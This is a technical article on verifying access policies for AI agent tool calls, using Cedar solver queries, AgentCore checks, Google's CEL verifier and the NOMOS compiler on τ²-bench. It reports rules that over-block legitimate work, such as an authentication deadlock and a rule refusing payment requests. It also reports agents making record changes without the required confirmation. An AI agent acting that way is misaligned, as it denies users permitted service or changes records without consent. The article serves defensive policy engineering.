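When a tool's schema changes, existing safety proofs still apply if every input that is valid under the new schema was also valid under the old one. This is true, for example, if a shop lowers the maximum refund in its refund tool's schema to $5,000. If the shop instead changes the schema to allow cents, the new schema accepts 499.50 and the old one doesn't, so the proofs have to be run again.

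Schema B contains schema A exactly when no input satisfies A and violates B. A program can test containment by looking for such an input, which would be a witness that containment fails. JSON Schema can express "satisfies A and violates B" as a single schema, using `allOf` and `not`, so a method that decides whether a schema accepts at least one input also decides containment.

Both problems are very hard in the worst case. *JSON Schema Inclusion through Refutational Normalization* (2026) traces this to earlier work by Pezoa and colleagues, who showed that JSON Schema can simulate tree automata, simple machines that accept or reject branching data. Satisfiability, the question of whether any valid input exists, is therefore EXPTIME-hard, so the time any algorithm needs can grow exponentially with the size of the schema. Methods developed for XML, an older data format, don't fully carry over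 because they treat schemas as tree automata, which can't express JSON Schema's `uniqueItems` keyword, a ban on repeated values in a list.

Ordinary schemas are usually much easier. *Type Safety with JSON Subschema* (2019) presents a checker that rewrites both schemas in a simpler standard form and then compares them type by type. In an evaluation on 8,548 pairs of schemas from web, cloud and AI applications, the checker answered correctly for 94% of the pairs and gave no answer for the rest, roughly 500. When checking a translation, no answer is better than a wrong one, because a developer can examine an undecided pair by hand but would probably trust a wrong answer.

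The 2019 evaluation predates the version of JSON Schema that MCP now uses, and the 2026 paper covers only "Classical" JSON Schema, the versions before 2019. *Validation of Modern JSON Schema* (2023) covers the later versions, but it is about validation, which means checking whether a single input fits a schema. Containment compares two sets of inputs, both of which may be infinite. The 94% figure and the results for Classical JSON Schema may therefore not hold for current MCP tools.

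### What the July 2026 change adds

Hungerford (2025) proposed the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema as MCP's default in autumn 2025, and the November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) already used it. The July 2026 release kept that version and only lifted the restriction on top-level keywords. Individual fields could already have complicated schemas, but the old top level, which listed the fields and which of them were required, fits a Cedar record well.

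The new top-level keywords translate much less well. In the lookup tool from McBride and Hungerford, which accepts an `id` or a `name`, both fields appear only inside the `oneOf` alternatives. Version 0.3.0 of Cedar's parser reads only `properties`, `required` and `$defs` (shared definitions) at the top level, so it finds no fields and produces an empty list of inputs. A rule about `name` would then fail validation, which at least alerts its author.

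The tool's developer could repeat both fields in a top-level `properties` list. The record would then have an optional `id` and an optional `name`, but the `oneOf` condition would still be missing. The solver's search would include calls with neither field and calls with valid values for both, all of which the schema rejects.

Let I mean that the call has a valid `id`, and N that it has a valid `name`. The schema requires exactly one of these to be true, written (I ∧ ¬N) ∨ (N ∧ ¬I), where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". A solver can handle this formula, but a Cedar record cannot contain it, so someone has to add it separately.

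Complexity becomes a problem again when `oneOf` has many alternatives. With ten alternatives, "exactly one" means ten cases, each with one alternative that matches and nine that don't. If each alternative can fail in three ways, for instance because a field is missing, has the wrong type or is too short, the nine failures can combine in 3⁹ = 19,683 ways, which makes 196,830 combinations over all ten cases. SMT solvers are designed to avoid listing them all, but a procedure that expands the schema first can run out of time or memory. According to the 2026 inclusion paper, this growth through negation is a particular difficulty of JSON Schema, and `oneOf` introduces negation even in schemas that never use `not`.

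Caldeira's bank-transfer tool uses the new keywords in other ways. Its strict schema has one alternative for internal transfers and another for wire transfers. An `if`/`then` condition requires an approval code for amounts above $10,000, which translates easily into logic as "the amount is at most $10,000 or the code is present." The schema also sets `unevaluatedProperties` to false, which bans any field that no matching part of the schema covers. Whether a field is allowed can therefore depend on which alternative matched, so a translator can't build one fixed list of permitted fields.

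A schema can also refer to shared definitions stored elsewhere, which complicates translation. McBride and Hungerford prohibit software from automatically fetching these definitions over the network, since a malicious tool could use the references to make the host request internal addresses. They recommend rejecting a schema with an unresolved reference instead of treating it as permissive, and limiting schema depth and validation time. Cedar's parser is stricter and accepts only references to the `$defs` section. A schema that is legal under MCP may therefore need rewriting before it can be translated into Cedar.

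Moving a condition from a tool's description into its schema helps the server reject bad calls, but it helps the policy checker only if the translation keeps the condition. In the transfer example, a version 0.3.0 translation would lose the approval requirement, so a solver could report a $12,500 transfer without a code as permitted. The shop or bank could restate the requirement as a Cedar rule, but would then have to maintain it in two places, and the rule would ensure only that a code is present. The demonstration's code is a fixed value printed in the schema, where any agent can read it, and Caldeira advises verifying the approval on the server in a production system.

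## Running the checks with a solver

The refund policy is small enough for a developer to write its solver queries by hand. In each query, the translated schema supplies the unknowns and the rules supply most of the conditions.

### The refund policy as solver queries

To test coverage, the solver searches for a request that matches no rule. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, the query is:

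```
(declare-const amount Int)
(declare-const manager Bool)

(assert (and (<= 1 amount) (<= amount 10000)))     ; tool's schema
(assert (not (< amount 500)))                      ; not Rule 1
(assert (not (and (> amount 500) manager)))        ; not Rule 2, managers
(assert (not (and (> amount 500) (not manager))))  ; not Rule 2, others

(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The operator comes first in this notation, so `(< amount 500)` means the amount is below 500. Each `assert` line adds a condition that the solution must satisfy. The unknown `manager`, which is true or false, stands for the policy's test of the role tag. The order number and the note are missing because no rule uses them.

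The solver returns `sat` (satisfiable) and the amount 500, the gap already found by hand, with either value for `manager`. To check whether the gap contains any other amount, the shop can add `(assert (not (= amount 500)))` and run the query again. The solver then returns `unsat`, so 500 is the only amount in the gap.

Suppose the shop changes Rule 1 from "below 500" to "at most 500". The Rule 1 line becomes `(assert (not (<= amount 500)))`, which requires an amount above 500, while the Rule 2 lines still exclude all such amounts. The solver returns `unsat`, which proves coverage. Changing both parts of Rule 2 to "at least 500" instead would also give `unsat`. Since both repairs pass the coverage query, the shop has to decide whether a clerk may refund exactly $500, which the first repair allows and the second refuses.

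For safety, the solver searches for a permitted refund above $500 by someone who isn't a manager. With the first repair in place, the declarations and the schema line stay the same and the remaining conditions become:

```
(assert (or (<= amount 500)
            (and (> amount 500) manager)))         ; a permit matches
(assert (not (and (> amount 500) (not manager))))  ; no forbid matches
(assert (and (> amount 500) (not manager)))        ; request is in B
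```

The answer is `unsat`. The last two lines contradict each other directly, because the shop's `forbid` has the same condition as its safety requirement. The query is more informative without the `forbid` line, and the answer is still `unsat` because the permissions alone allow amounts above 500 only for managers. Removing the schema line doesn't change the answer either.

The usefulness query looks for a request in G that the policy refuses. It returns a manager's refund of $500 on the original policy and has no solution on the repaired one.

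An `unsat` answer can also come from a mistake in the query. Swapping the schema's bounds, for instance, would make every query return `unsat`. Running only the declarations and the schema line catches this mistake, because they should return `sat`.

### From Cedar rules to a formula

Cedar's symbolic compiler writes such formulas automatically, as *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes. The compiler translates a `Long` into a 64-bit number, a `String` into a string, and a record into a structure with a slot for each field. The slot for an optional field contains either `none` or `some` value. The result of an expression is likewise `some` value if evaluation succeeds and `none` if it produces an error. A rule matches only if its result is `some true`, so a rule that produces an error does not match. This agrees with the engine, which skips such rules.

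The compiler works separately on each combination of principal type, action and resource type that the schema allows. A gateway with twenty tools and one kind of user therefore needs at least twenty queries to check a property for all its tools.

Cedar supplies ready-made checks for the compiler, and each has a version that returns a counterexample. To check coverage, the shop can test whether the copy of its policy with every `forbid` changed to `permit` allows every request. On the original refund policy, the check fails and returns a request for $500 as a counterexample. On the repaired policy, it succeeds for every `Long`, and therefore for every value in the schema's range.

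For safety, the shop can describe B as a second Cedar policy that it never deploys:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500 }
unless { principal.hasTag("role") &&
         principal.getTag("role") == "manager" };
```

Cedar's disjointness check then looks for a request that both policies permit. If it finds none, that proves sem(P) ∩ B = ∅, and no one has to write SMT-LIB.

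### AgentCore's stages

AgentCore starts with type checking. Cedar's validator checks each rule against the schema that AgentCore generates from the tool definitions. It does this once for every combination of types, filling in the action each time. For an order lookup tool, for example, the refund rule's test for `process_refund` is certain to be false, so the validator ignores the rest of the rule. Otherwise, it would report an error because the lookup tool has no `amount`.

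Type checking doesn't catch contradictions between values. AWS's rule for customers who are both "Gold" and "Platinum" passes, because each comparison is between two strings. Finding the fault takes Cedar Analysis, which runs a solver on the compiled rules. If t is the customer's tier and a is the refund amount, the rule's condition is:

t = "Gold" ∧ t = "Platinum" ∧ a ≤ 1000

The first two parts require "Gold" and "Platinum" to be the same string. No request satisfies this, whatever the amount, so the rule never applies.

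Changing only the operator, from `&&` to the intended `||`, would introduce another fault. Cedar groups `&&` before `||`, so the `hasTag` test at the start of the rule would protect only the comparison with "Gold". For a customer with no tier, the rule would then try to read a tag that doesn't exist. The fix also requires parentheses around the two comparisons.

The discount rule for quantities of "at least 100 or below 100" has the opposite fault, since it matches every order. To check this, the solver searches for a request that the rule doesn't match. Such a request would need a quantity q with both q < 100 and q ≥ 100, which is impossible. The rule's third alternative, which admits platinum customers, therefore makes no difference.

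AgentCore runs these checks on each rule that a language model drafts from a plain-language description. When a developer attaches policies to a gateway, Cedar Analysis also examines the whole set. This stage catches AWS's permission for gold customers' refunds below $100, which the prohibition on refunds below $500 cancels. For the permission to have any effect, some request must satisfy:

t = "Gold" ∧ a < 100 ∧ ¬((t = "Gold" ∨ t = "Platinum") ∧ a < 500)

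Since t is "Gold", the last part reduces to a ≥ 500, which contradicts a < 100. The permission is useless.

If the `forbid` covered only refunds below $50, gold customers could still get refunds from $50 to $99, and this check would report nothing. That is reasonable because prohibitions exist to limit permissions, but an author who accidentally removes half of a permission gets no warning.

The command-line tool in AWS's open-source toolkit looks for two more faults in a policy set. One is a "shadowed" permission, which adds nothing because another `permit` already covers all its requests. For example, a permission for refunds below $500 shadows one for refunds below $100. The other is an agent tool for which the set denies every request. The command-line tool doesn't look for a `forbid` that can never apply. Such a rule changes no decision, so comparing decisions can't reveal it. The Cedar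 compiler's separate analysis of whether a single rule ever matches would find it. AWS describes the command-line tool as a demonstration that covers only a subset of the possible checks.

### Comparing an old policy with a new one

A comparison takes two queries. One looks for a request that the new policy permits and the old one refuses, and the other looks for the reverse. The answers determine the result:

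| Newly permitted request | Newly refused request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Equivalent |
| Found | None | More permissive |
| None | Found | Less permissive |
| Found | Found | Incomparable |

In AWS's discount rule, let q be the quantity, and let L mean that the order contains limited-edition products. The edit changes the condition from q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬L to q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(L ∧ q > 200).

A newly permitted order must satisfy the new condition and fail the old one, so it has L true and a quantity from 50 to 200. That range contains 151 quantities, including 73, the quantity in AWS's example. No order is newly refused, because the old condition requires L to be false and the new exception applies only when L is true. The new policy is therefore more permissive for discounts. The edit didn't affect the refund rule in the same policy set, and the tool reports the two versions as equivalent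 for refunds.

Cutler and colleagues give an example of a change in the other direction, from a to-do list application. The original policy lets every user create lists and see the lists they own, while a separate `forbid` stops interns from creating lists. The new version replaces the `forbid` with an exception for interns inside the permission, but the exception covers seeing lists as well as creating them. The comparison returns a counterexample in which Aaron, an intern, can no longer see his own lists. Restricting the exception to list creation fixes this.

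The schema can affect the result of a comparison. In another of their examples, a developer splits a rule that covers a list of actions into separate rules for each action. The two versions are equivalent unless the schema groups another action under one of those listed, in which case the original rule covers that action and the new rules don't.

The same thing could happen in AgentCore, where AWS puts every tool's action in a group called `CallTool`. A rule that permits the whole group and a rule that names every current tool are equivalent until somebody adds a tool. A developer should therefore repeat the comparison when the tool listing changes, even if nobody has edited the policy.

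These checks are fast enough to run on every edit. In tests by Cutler and colleagues on three sample applications, the median time to compile and solve a comparison ranged from about 45 to 134 milliseconds. Torlak reports that a demonstration tool, run on eight sample applications, took less than 20 milliseconds to generate a query and less than 40 to solve it. It also found likely authoring mistakes in three of the eight. The samples are small, however, so these times may not hold for a company with thousands of rules.

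### What the two validation modes check

AWS's *Policy create and update* describes two validation modes that a developer can choose between when adding a rule directly to AgentCore. In both modes, AgentCore checks the rule against the schemas of all gateways that use the same policy engine. Under `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS`, it then analyzes the rule together with every rule already in the engine, looking for policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or ineffective, and rejects the new rule if it finds any. Under `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, it stops after the schema checks.

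In the second mode, AgentCore never runs the analysis, although the mode's name suggests that it does and disregards the results. There are therefore no findings to review later. AgentCore would accept the impossible Gold-and-Platinum rule, the discount for every order and the cancelled refund permission, because none of them violates the schema. It would still reject a misspelled tool name or a comparison between a string and a number.

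In strict mode, whether a rule passes can depend on the rules already in the engine. For example, the permission for gold customers is ineffective only if the engine also contains the `forbid`.

A developer also has to check that a rule took effect. AgentCore first responds with the status `CREATING`, which changes to `ACTIVE` or `CREATE_FAILED` once validation finishes. A script that reads only the first response could continue as if a new limit were in force even though AgentCore had rejected it.

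AWS's example of a successful rule forbids refunds when `context.amount` exceeds 1000. This seems to conflict with AWS's description of the schema, which puts all tool arguments under `context.input`. A developer who copies the example would probably have to correct the field before the rule passed.

Either mode could miss the refund policy's gap at $500, because the three kinds of finding concern rules that do too much, too little or nothing, and none of the refund rules has these faults. A shop that wants to be sure its rules cover every case should run its own check for gaps.

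### What Cedar's proofs guarantee

Cedar's developers have proved one theorem about the type checker and others about the symbolic compiler. They used Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that checks each step of a proof.

The theorem about the type checker is called validation soundness. If a rule passes validation, and the request and the stored data fit the schema, then evaluating the rule gives true or false and not an error, with a few exceptions. Cedar's documentation lists three:

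- **Integer overflow.** The result of a calculation may not fit in 64 bits.
- **Missing entities.** A rule may read an attribute of a user or resource that isn't in the data.
- **Malformed special values.** A rule may try to convert text such as "XYZ" into an IP address. The validator's default strict mode prevents this by requiring such values to appear literally in the rule.

The refund rules do no arithmetic, so they can't overflow. Suppose, however, that the tool had a second integer field, `shipping`, and the shop forbade clerks from refunding more than $500 in total:

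```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount + context.input.shipping > 500 }
unless { principal.hasTag("role") &&
         principal.getTag("role") == "manager" };
```

This rule passes type checking. But if a clerk's agent sends an amount of 499 and a shipping charge of 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, the largest possible `Long`, the sum overflows and Cedar skips the `forbid`. Rule 1 then permits the call because 499 is below its limit, even though the `forbid` would have stopped a total of $501. If the tool's schema sets a maximum for `shipping` and some program enforces it, the call never reaches the tool.

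The symbolic compiler represents errors as `none`, so it can find this case. Cedar's check that a rule never produces errors would return such a request. A safety check on the total would too, if the check itself doesn't overflow. For example, the requirement could forbid clerks from making any request in which either field alone exceeds 500.

The soundness theorem also depends on the application supplying requests and data that fit the schema, which Cedar doesn't check by default when it makes a decision. In an example from its documentation, the schema requires every employee to have a `name`, but the application supplies a record with `firstName` instead. A valid rule that reads `name` then fails, and Cedar ignores it. To check requests and data against the schema, the application has to call functions that Cedar provides.

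*How We Built Cedar*, a 2024 paper on the language's development, claims that the symbolic compiler's encoding is sound, complete and decidable. Soundness means that if the solver finds no violation, no request that fits the Cedar schema violates the property being checked. Completeness means that if the solver finds a violation, a real request exists that causes it. Decidability means that an algorithm can always settle the question in finite time, although a particular solver may still reach its time limit.

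Groups of users show why these properties are hard to achieve together. Cedar lets one team belong to another, but never in a circle. Without this restriction, a solver could return a counterexample in which team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. A formula that banned circles among all possible teams would exclude this counterexample, but such formulas are undecidable and can make the solver time out. Cutler and colleagues instead apply the ban only to the entities that a rule can refer to. They show that this is enough, because a rule can refer to only finitely many entities.

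By 2024, they had proved soundness and completeness on paper and were still working on the Lean proofs. Torlak has since verified in Lean the compiler and the part that turns a solver's answer into a concrete request. The proofs exposed subtle bugs in how the compiler simplified formulas and handled errors.

The proofs don't cover all of the software. Torlak's framework doesn't verify the solver, so a bug in the solver could produce a false result. The production version of Cedar is written in Rust, and its developers compare it with the Lean version on large numbers of random inputs. By 2024, their random testing had uncovered nearly two dozen bugs. The comparison is strong evidence that the two versions agree, but it doesn't prove that they do.

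The guarantees also apply to requests that are valid under the Cedar schema, which can differ from the tool's JSON Schema. The clerk's refund of −50 dollars, for example, is valid under the Cedar schema but invalid under the JSON Schema. AWS's statement that the analysis has no false positives therefore doesn't rule out findings about calls that the tool's schema forbids.

### Google's verifier for CEL

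Google's verifier, which uses the Z3 solver, answers similar questions about conditions in CEL. In one example of an equivalence check, a rule allows ports 80 and 443 in a production environment. An AI agent shortens it to:

```
is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443
```

CEL also groups `&&` before `||`, so the production test now applies only to port 80. The verifier reports "Violated" and returns port 443 outside production as a counterexample. Parentheses around the two port tests fix the rule.

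The shop can express its safety requirement directly with the verifier's `assume` and `assert` statements. It would assume that the amount is above 500 and the user isn't a manager, and assert that the policy refuses the request. These statements are in the same file as the rules, so an automated pipeline can check them after every edit. With Cedar, the shop has to keep its description of B in a separate policy and set up the comparison itself.

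CEL lets developers call functions they have written themselves, and the verifier may not have a formula for what such a function does. Suppose the refund policy calls a custom function that scores a customer's history. If a possible violation depends on the score, the verifier reports "Inconclusive". Google designed this result to avoid interrupting developers with false alarms, but it also means that the safety requirement has not been proved. A pipeline that blocks only "Violated" results would let the policy through, so a team that needs a guarantee should also block "Inconclusive" results.

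The verifier also limits how deeply it examines nested data, such as lists that contain other lists. Developers can raise the limit, but checks then take longer. In general, a bounded search that finds no violation doesn't rule out violations in data nested beyond the bound, and Google's announcement doesn't explain what "Verified" means for such data. The limit is unlikely to affect a rule about a single refund amount, but it could affect one that compares whole orders, each with a list of products and a list of options for each product.

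Cedar avoids both problems by being a smaller language. It has no general loops, and all its built-in operations can be translated into logic. Policy writers give up some expressive power, including the regular expressions that a rule about order numbers might need. Google promises that every "Violated" result is a real bug, but its announcement describes engineering measures and doesn't cite a proof like Cedar's.

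### A limit of 5,000 that should have been 500

If a developer types 5,000 wherever the repaired refund policy should have 500, every rule still passes type checking. Each rule matches some requests but not all, no prohibition cancels a permission, and the coverage query returns `unsat`. The built-in checks therefore report no problem, even though a clerk can now refund $5,000.

The safety query does find the mistake, because the shop wrote B separately with a limit of $500. The query might return a clerk's refund of $501. Nothing in the tool's schema or the policy implies the $500 limit. The schema allows refunds up to $10,000, and a different shop might want to let its clerks refund $5,000.

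Comparing versions helps if the previous policy had the right limit. The tool would then report the new policy as more permissive, and a reviewer would have to decide whether the shop meant to raise the limit. If the first version already contained the mistake, there is no correct policy to compare it with.

Vatsa and colleagues contrast such mistakes with memory bugs. A program that writes outside its allotted memory can crash, and a tester can recognize the fault without knowing what the program is for. Reading another user's record causes no crash, and it is a fault only if somebody intended to prevent it. Vatsa and colleagues therefore fix the limits before anyone writes the policy. One kind of limit, a "ceiling", is a Cedar policy that sets the most the final policy may permit. For the refund tool, the ceiling would let clerks refund at most $500, so the policy with the 5,000 limit would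 fail the inclusion check against it.

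## Finding broken rules from the schema alone, without a solver

Most organizations write their policies in prose. A language model can turn the prose into rules, but some of the rules may be plainly unworkable. For example, a retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. A model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool until the agent has authenticated the customer. The blocked tools included the two that perform authentication, so the agent could never have called any tool.

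*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that finds such faults without a solver by comparing names, such as those of the tools and their arguments. All three authors work for Corners, a company that keeps the compiler private but has published the rules it produced. They tested it mainly on the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, where the agent serves simulated customers.

### From sentences to rules

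A NOMOS rule consists of a named condition, the tools it guards and the policy sentence it came from. A "forbidden" rule blocks its tools while the condition is true, and a "precondition" blocks them until the condition becomes true. No rule grants permission, so the system allows any call that no rule blocks, and a policy sentence the compiler misses has no effect.

The conditions come from a fixed list that people write in advance, with 34 for the benchmark's airline, retail and telecom domains. Each is a small program that checks the call's arguments and facts from tool results or the customer's messages. The agent's own claims don't count as facts. If a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call but a forbidden rule lets it through, so the compiler generally uses preconditions for confirmations and authorizations.

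Two tables accompany the list. One gives the arguments each condition reads, and the other gives the tools that can lift the condition's block. The second table contains information that an input schema lacks. For example, the schema of `find_user_id_by_email` shows that the tool takes an email address, but not that a successful call authenticates the customer. The checks therefore depend on some human knowledge of the tools as well as their schemas.

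The compiler works in four passes. Parse splits the policy into clauses. Extract, the only pass that uses a language model, generates candidate rules for each clause. Each candidate can only block a tool under a condition from the list, and ordinary code then classifies the rule as "forbidden" or "precondition". In an earlier version without this restriction, some candidates blocked exactly what the policy allowed. Extract runs five times because the model's answers vary.

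The Resolve step checks every candidate against the tool schemas and the two tables, then keeps the rules that a majority of the five runs produced. The Materialize step writes out these rules with a record of every repair and rejection.

For example, the airline policy bars customers from modifying basic economy flights. Extract turns this into a forbidden rule with the condition `cabin_is_basic_economy` on the tool `update_reservation_flights`. Resolve passes the rule because the condition is on the list, the tool exists, and the tool accepts `reservation_id`, the one argument the condition reads.

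### What the checks look for

Let T be the set of tools that a candidate rule guards, and E the set of tools that can lift its block. If T and E overlap, the rule blocks at least one tool that could lift the block, as in the authentication example. Resolve replaces T with T ∖ E, so the rule no longer guards the two authentication tools but still guards the rest of T.

A rule may also depend on an argument that its tool lacks. One sentence in the retail policy requires the agent to collect all the items to be changed into a list before making a call. The model attached the resulting rule to four tools, but the tools for changing an order's address and payment method take no list of items. Resolve detached the rule from those two. On τ²-bench, a rule with this mistake would block every call to the tool. In a version of NOMOS for another benchmark, it never blocks anything.

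This check finds a fault only if the tool accepts none of the arguments that the condition reads, so it would not flag a condition that needs two arguments when the tool accepts just one of them.

Some conditions can never be met because E contains no tool that exists in the domain. For example, the model proposed an authentication rule for the airline, which has no authentication tools. NOMOS checks only whether a suitable tool exists here, whereas the solver that caught AWS's Gold-and-Platinum rule examined values.

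Two rules can also require contradictory states. If one rule allowed exchanges only for pending orders and another only for delivered ones, no order could be exchanged. When the gateway loads a file with such a conflict, it detaches the tool from both rules. This removes the conflict, but if the gateway allows calls by default, it also leaves the tool without either restriction.

The airline policy requires a customer's explicit "yes" before any change to the booking database. The model also attached this requirement to eight read-only tools, so a customer would have had to approve a flight-status lookup. Resolve limits confirmation rules to tools that change records. It also rejects rules that apply to "all tools" if it can't narrow them to specific ones.

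Apart from the search for contradictory states, these checks examine one rule at a time, so they can miss a deadlock between rules. Suppose tools A and B are both blocked, and calling either one lifts the block on the other. Neither rule blocks its own remedy, but the agent can never call either tool. Yu and colleagues built a two-rule file of this kind, and it loaded without a warning. Finding such deadlocks might not require a solver. A program could start with the tools that are free to run and work out, step by step, which others they unlock.

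### How many rules were broken

Yu and colleagues used gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, to extract the rules. It produced 79 candidates for the airline and 53 for retail:

| Outcome | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked its own remedy (repaired) | 0 | 4 |
| Confirmation on read-only tools (repaired) | 5 | 0 |
| Missing argument | 8 (rejected) | 1 (repaired) |
| No tool could satisfy the condition (rejected) | 5 | 0 |
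| Applied to "all tools" (rejected) | 11 | 2 |
| Too few votes (rejected) | 3 | 1 |
| Duplicate (merged) | 42 | 45 |
| Enforced | 10 | 5 |

The first five rows are structural defects. They add up to 29 airline candidates (36.7%) and 7 retail candidates (13.2%). No candidate named a tool that didn't exist.

Of the 79 airline candidates, 10 became separate rules, as did 5 of the 53 retail candidates. Most of the others were not broken. Extract runs on the same policy five times, so it produces the same rule repeatedly, and the vote merges the copies. Repaired candidates also go on to the vote. Structural checks rejected 24 airline candidates and 2 retail candidates outright.

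The percentages also count repeated mistakes separately. Five of the airline candidates attached a clause about travel insurance to the flight-change tool, which lacks the argument the clause needs. The share of distinct mistakes could therefore differ from 36.7%.

Checking was still necessary with a stronger model. A frontier model (one of the most capable available) produced 91 candidates from the airline policy, and six of them used an argument that the tool didn't have. Five of the six attached the insurance clause to the baggage tool. The compiler then emitted 15 rules, one of which required authentication for all 14 airline tools. That rule would have refused every call, but the gateway removed it on loading.

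To test what the checks contribute, Yu and colleagues reran the extraction and compiled the same 69 airline and 46 retail candidates with and without them. With all the checks, the compiler produced 8 airline rules and 4 retail rules, none of them inoperable. With no checks, it produced 14 airline rules, 8 of them inoperable, and 5 retail rules, 3 of them inoperable, including the authentication deadlock.

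The test for inoperable rules looked for three faults: a rule that blocks its own remedy, a condition that no tool can satisfy, and a missing argument. Resolve checks for the same three, so, as expected, none remained. The experiment shows that these faults are common enough to matter when nobody checks for them, but it can't measure how many other faults remain.

### Replaying recorded conversations

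A rule can pass every name check and still forbid the wrong thing. For example, the telecom policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is when the agent should send them.

NOMOS can detect this by replaying the rules over recorded conversations in which the agent worked without a gateway. For each rule and tool, it calculates the share of calls the rule would have refused in conversations that passed the benchmark's scoring, and flags the pair if that share reaches 90%. In the telecom recordings, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). The same condition was attached to a tool that resumes a suspended phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. A developer should therefore detach the rule from the payment tool and keep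 it on the line-resuming tool.

The replay flagged nothing in the airline and retail rules that went into the main tests. The highest refusal rate was for a confirmation rule that would have refused five of six bookings (83.3%). Most refusals of this kind happened because the agent made a second change after a single "yes", but NOMOS requires a new confirmation for each attempt. One airline tool was never called in a passing conversation, so the replay couldn't assess its rule.

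This method has caught one bad rule so far, which refused 47 of 49 calls. Yu and colleagues set the 90% threshold with that result in mind, and it would miss a rule that wrongly refused half of all legitimate calls. Some of the refusals may be correct, because a passing score doesn't prove that every call in the conversation followed the policy.

### Policy violations on τ²-bench

In the main tests, gemma-4-26B played both the agent and the customer. It attempted 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 retail tasks four times each, with and without the gateway. Yu and colleagues wrote 16 airline rules and 11 retail rules just for scoring the calls, because scoring the gateway with its own rules would have been circular.

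| Test | Calls that change records | Violations | Rate | Rate if one "yes" covers several changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gateway | 353 | 234 | 66.3% | 36.8% |
| Airline, gateway | 116 | 3 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Retail, no gateway | 611 | 188 | 30.8% | 13.6% |
| Retail, gateway | 582 | 40 | 6.9% | 5.3% |

The scoring rules interpret the policy as requiring a separate confirmation for each change, and the last column shows how much the violation rates depend on that interpretation. If a customer can approve several announced changes at once, the rates without the gateway fall by about half, but the gateway still reduces them considerably.

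The table leaves out the calls that the gateway refused, 226 for the airline and 208 for retail. On the airline tasks, the gated agent made a third as many changes, so part of the improvement comes from acting less. In retail, it made almost as many changes as before, and violations still fell from 188 to 40.

Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involve two requirements that the compiler never turned into rules, one on where a refund may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. The scoring rules also lacked both requirements until Yu and colleagues added them after asking another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to review 160 calls. Adding them raised the gated retail rate from 3.3% to 6.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the scoring rules on only about half of the calls. Of the 77 disagreements, 30 were errors by the model and 43 were about how to interpret the confirmation requirement.

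The agent's success rate on airline tasks rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, although the confidence interval for this change includes zero. The improvement was statistically significant for succeeding on the same task in two, three or four attempts. On retail tasks, the success rate fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, which was not statistically significant.

The airline scores don't establish that the gated agent fulfils more legitimate requests, because the improvement could come from correctly refusing more often. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), which tests a model-based checker on the same benchmark, the correct response to 24 of the 50 airline tasks is to refuse. An agent that never changed anything might therefore score up to 48%, about the same as the gated agent. With another model, Llama-3.3-70B, success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, but the gated agent made only 28 changes in 250 conversations.

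Violation counts also vary widely between studies of the same benchmark. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 rules for the airline, retail and telecom policies in Lean, a proof assistant, and reviewed them by hand. They found at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records in 1,390 unguarded conversations across five Qwen models. Yu and colleagues counted 234 violations in 250 airline conversations. The studies used different models and scoring rules, so neither figure is a general estimate of how often agents break policies.

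### Cost and reach compared with a solver

The name checks take milliseconds, and the gateway then decides on each call in about 3 microseconds. Using a language model as the checker is much slower. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt a checker like the one in *PolicyGuard*, conversations took 74% longer on average, with no significant difference in task success.

The time saved over a solver matters much less, because a solver can also run before deployment. In Torlak's tests of Cedar's analysis, the slowest sample application had 15 rules and needed 448 queries, which took seven seconds in total. The proofs behind the analysis took about 500 hours of work, but its users don't have to repeat them.

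Preparing the rules takes more effort with either method. In *Soteria*, formalizing the policy for each benchmark took a few hours, mostly spent reading it and checking generated output. Some requirements still needed correction later, when the results were audited. NOMOS compiled the airline policy with 40 calls to a local model, but someone first had to write the conditions and the two tables. The published cost comparison doesn't include that work.

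A solver can find many faults that name checks miss, because it examines what a condition means. The refund policy would pass NOMOS's argument check because every rule reads `amount`, which `process_refund` accepts. That check would miss the gap at $500, as well as a limit of 5,000 that should have been 500. Cedar's validator already makes a similar argument check.

Name checks can also find a fault that a solver would normally miss. Suppose a developer wrote the authentication deadlock as a Cedar rule and gave each request a field for whether the customer is authenticated. The solver would report no problem, because the policy permits requests from authenticated customers and the formula omits the fact that a customer becomes authenticated only through a tool that the rule blocks. NOMOS finds the deadlock because its table contains that fact.

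A policy that passes the name checks can still permit a harmful call, even if every rule works, especially when calls are allowed by default. When Yu and colleagues replayed the compiled rules and the scoring rules over the unguarded conversations, the compiled rules refused 228 of the 234 airline calls that the scoring rules refused, but only 153 of 190 in retail. These figures measure agreement only on recorded calls. A solver could search all valid requests for a violation if someone had written down the missing requirements.

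The basic economy rule contains a different kind of mistake. The airline's policy lets these customers upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights, but the rule blocks every use of the flight-change tool. The rule passed the name checks, and the replay didn't flag it. The hand-written scoring rules contain the same mistake, so they counted ten legitimate cabin-change attempts as violations. Yu and colleagues found the mistake only when they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review the gateway's refusals and compared its objections with the policy and the transcripts. A solver could have found it only if someone had listed cabin upgrades among the requests that should pass.

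## Checking that the policy says what its authors meant

No schema check can detect the boundary mistake in AWS's documentation, where the requirement allows refunds of "$500 or less" but the rule tests for less than $500. A second requirement says that only the user "John" can process refunds. In shortened form, the rule reads:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
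when { principal.hasTag("username") &&
       principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
       context.input.amount < 500 };
```

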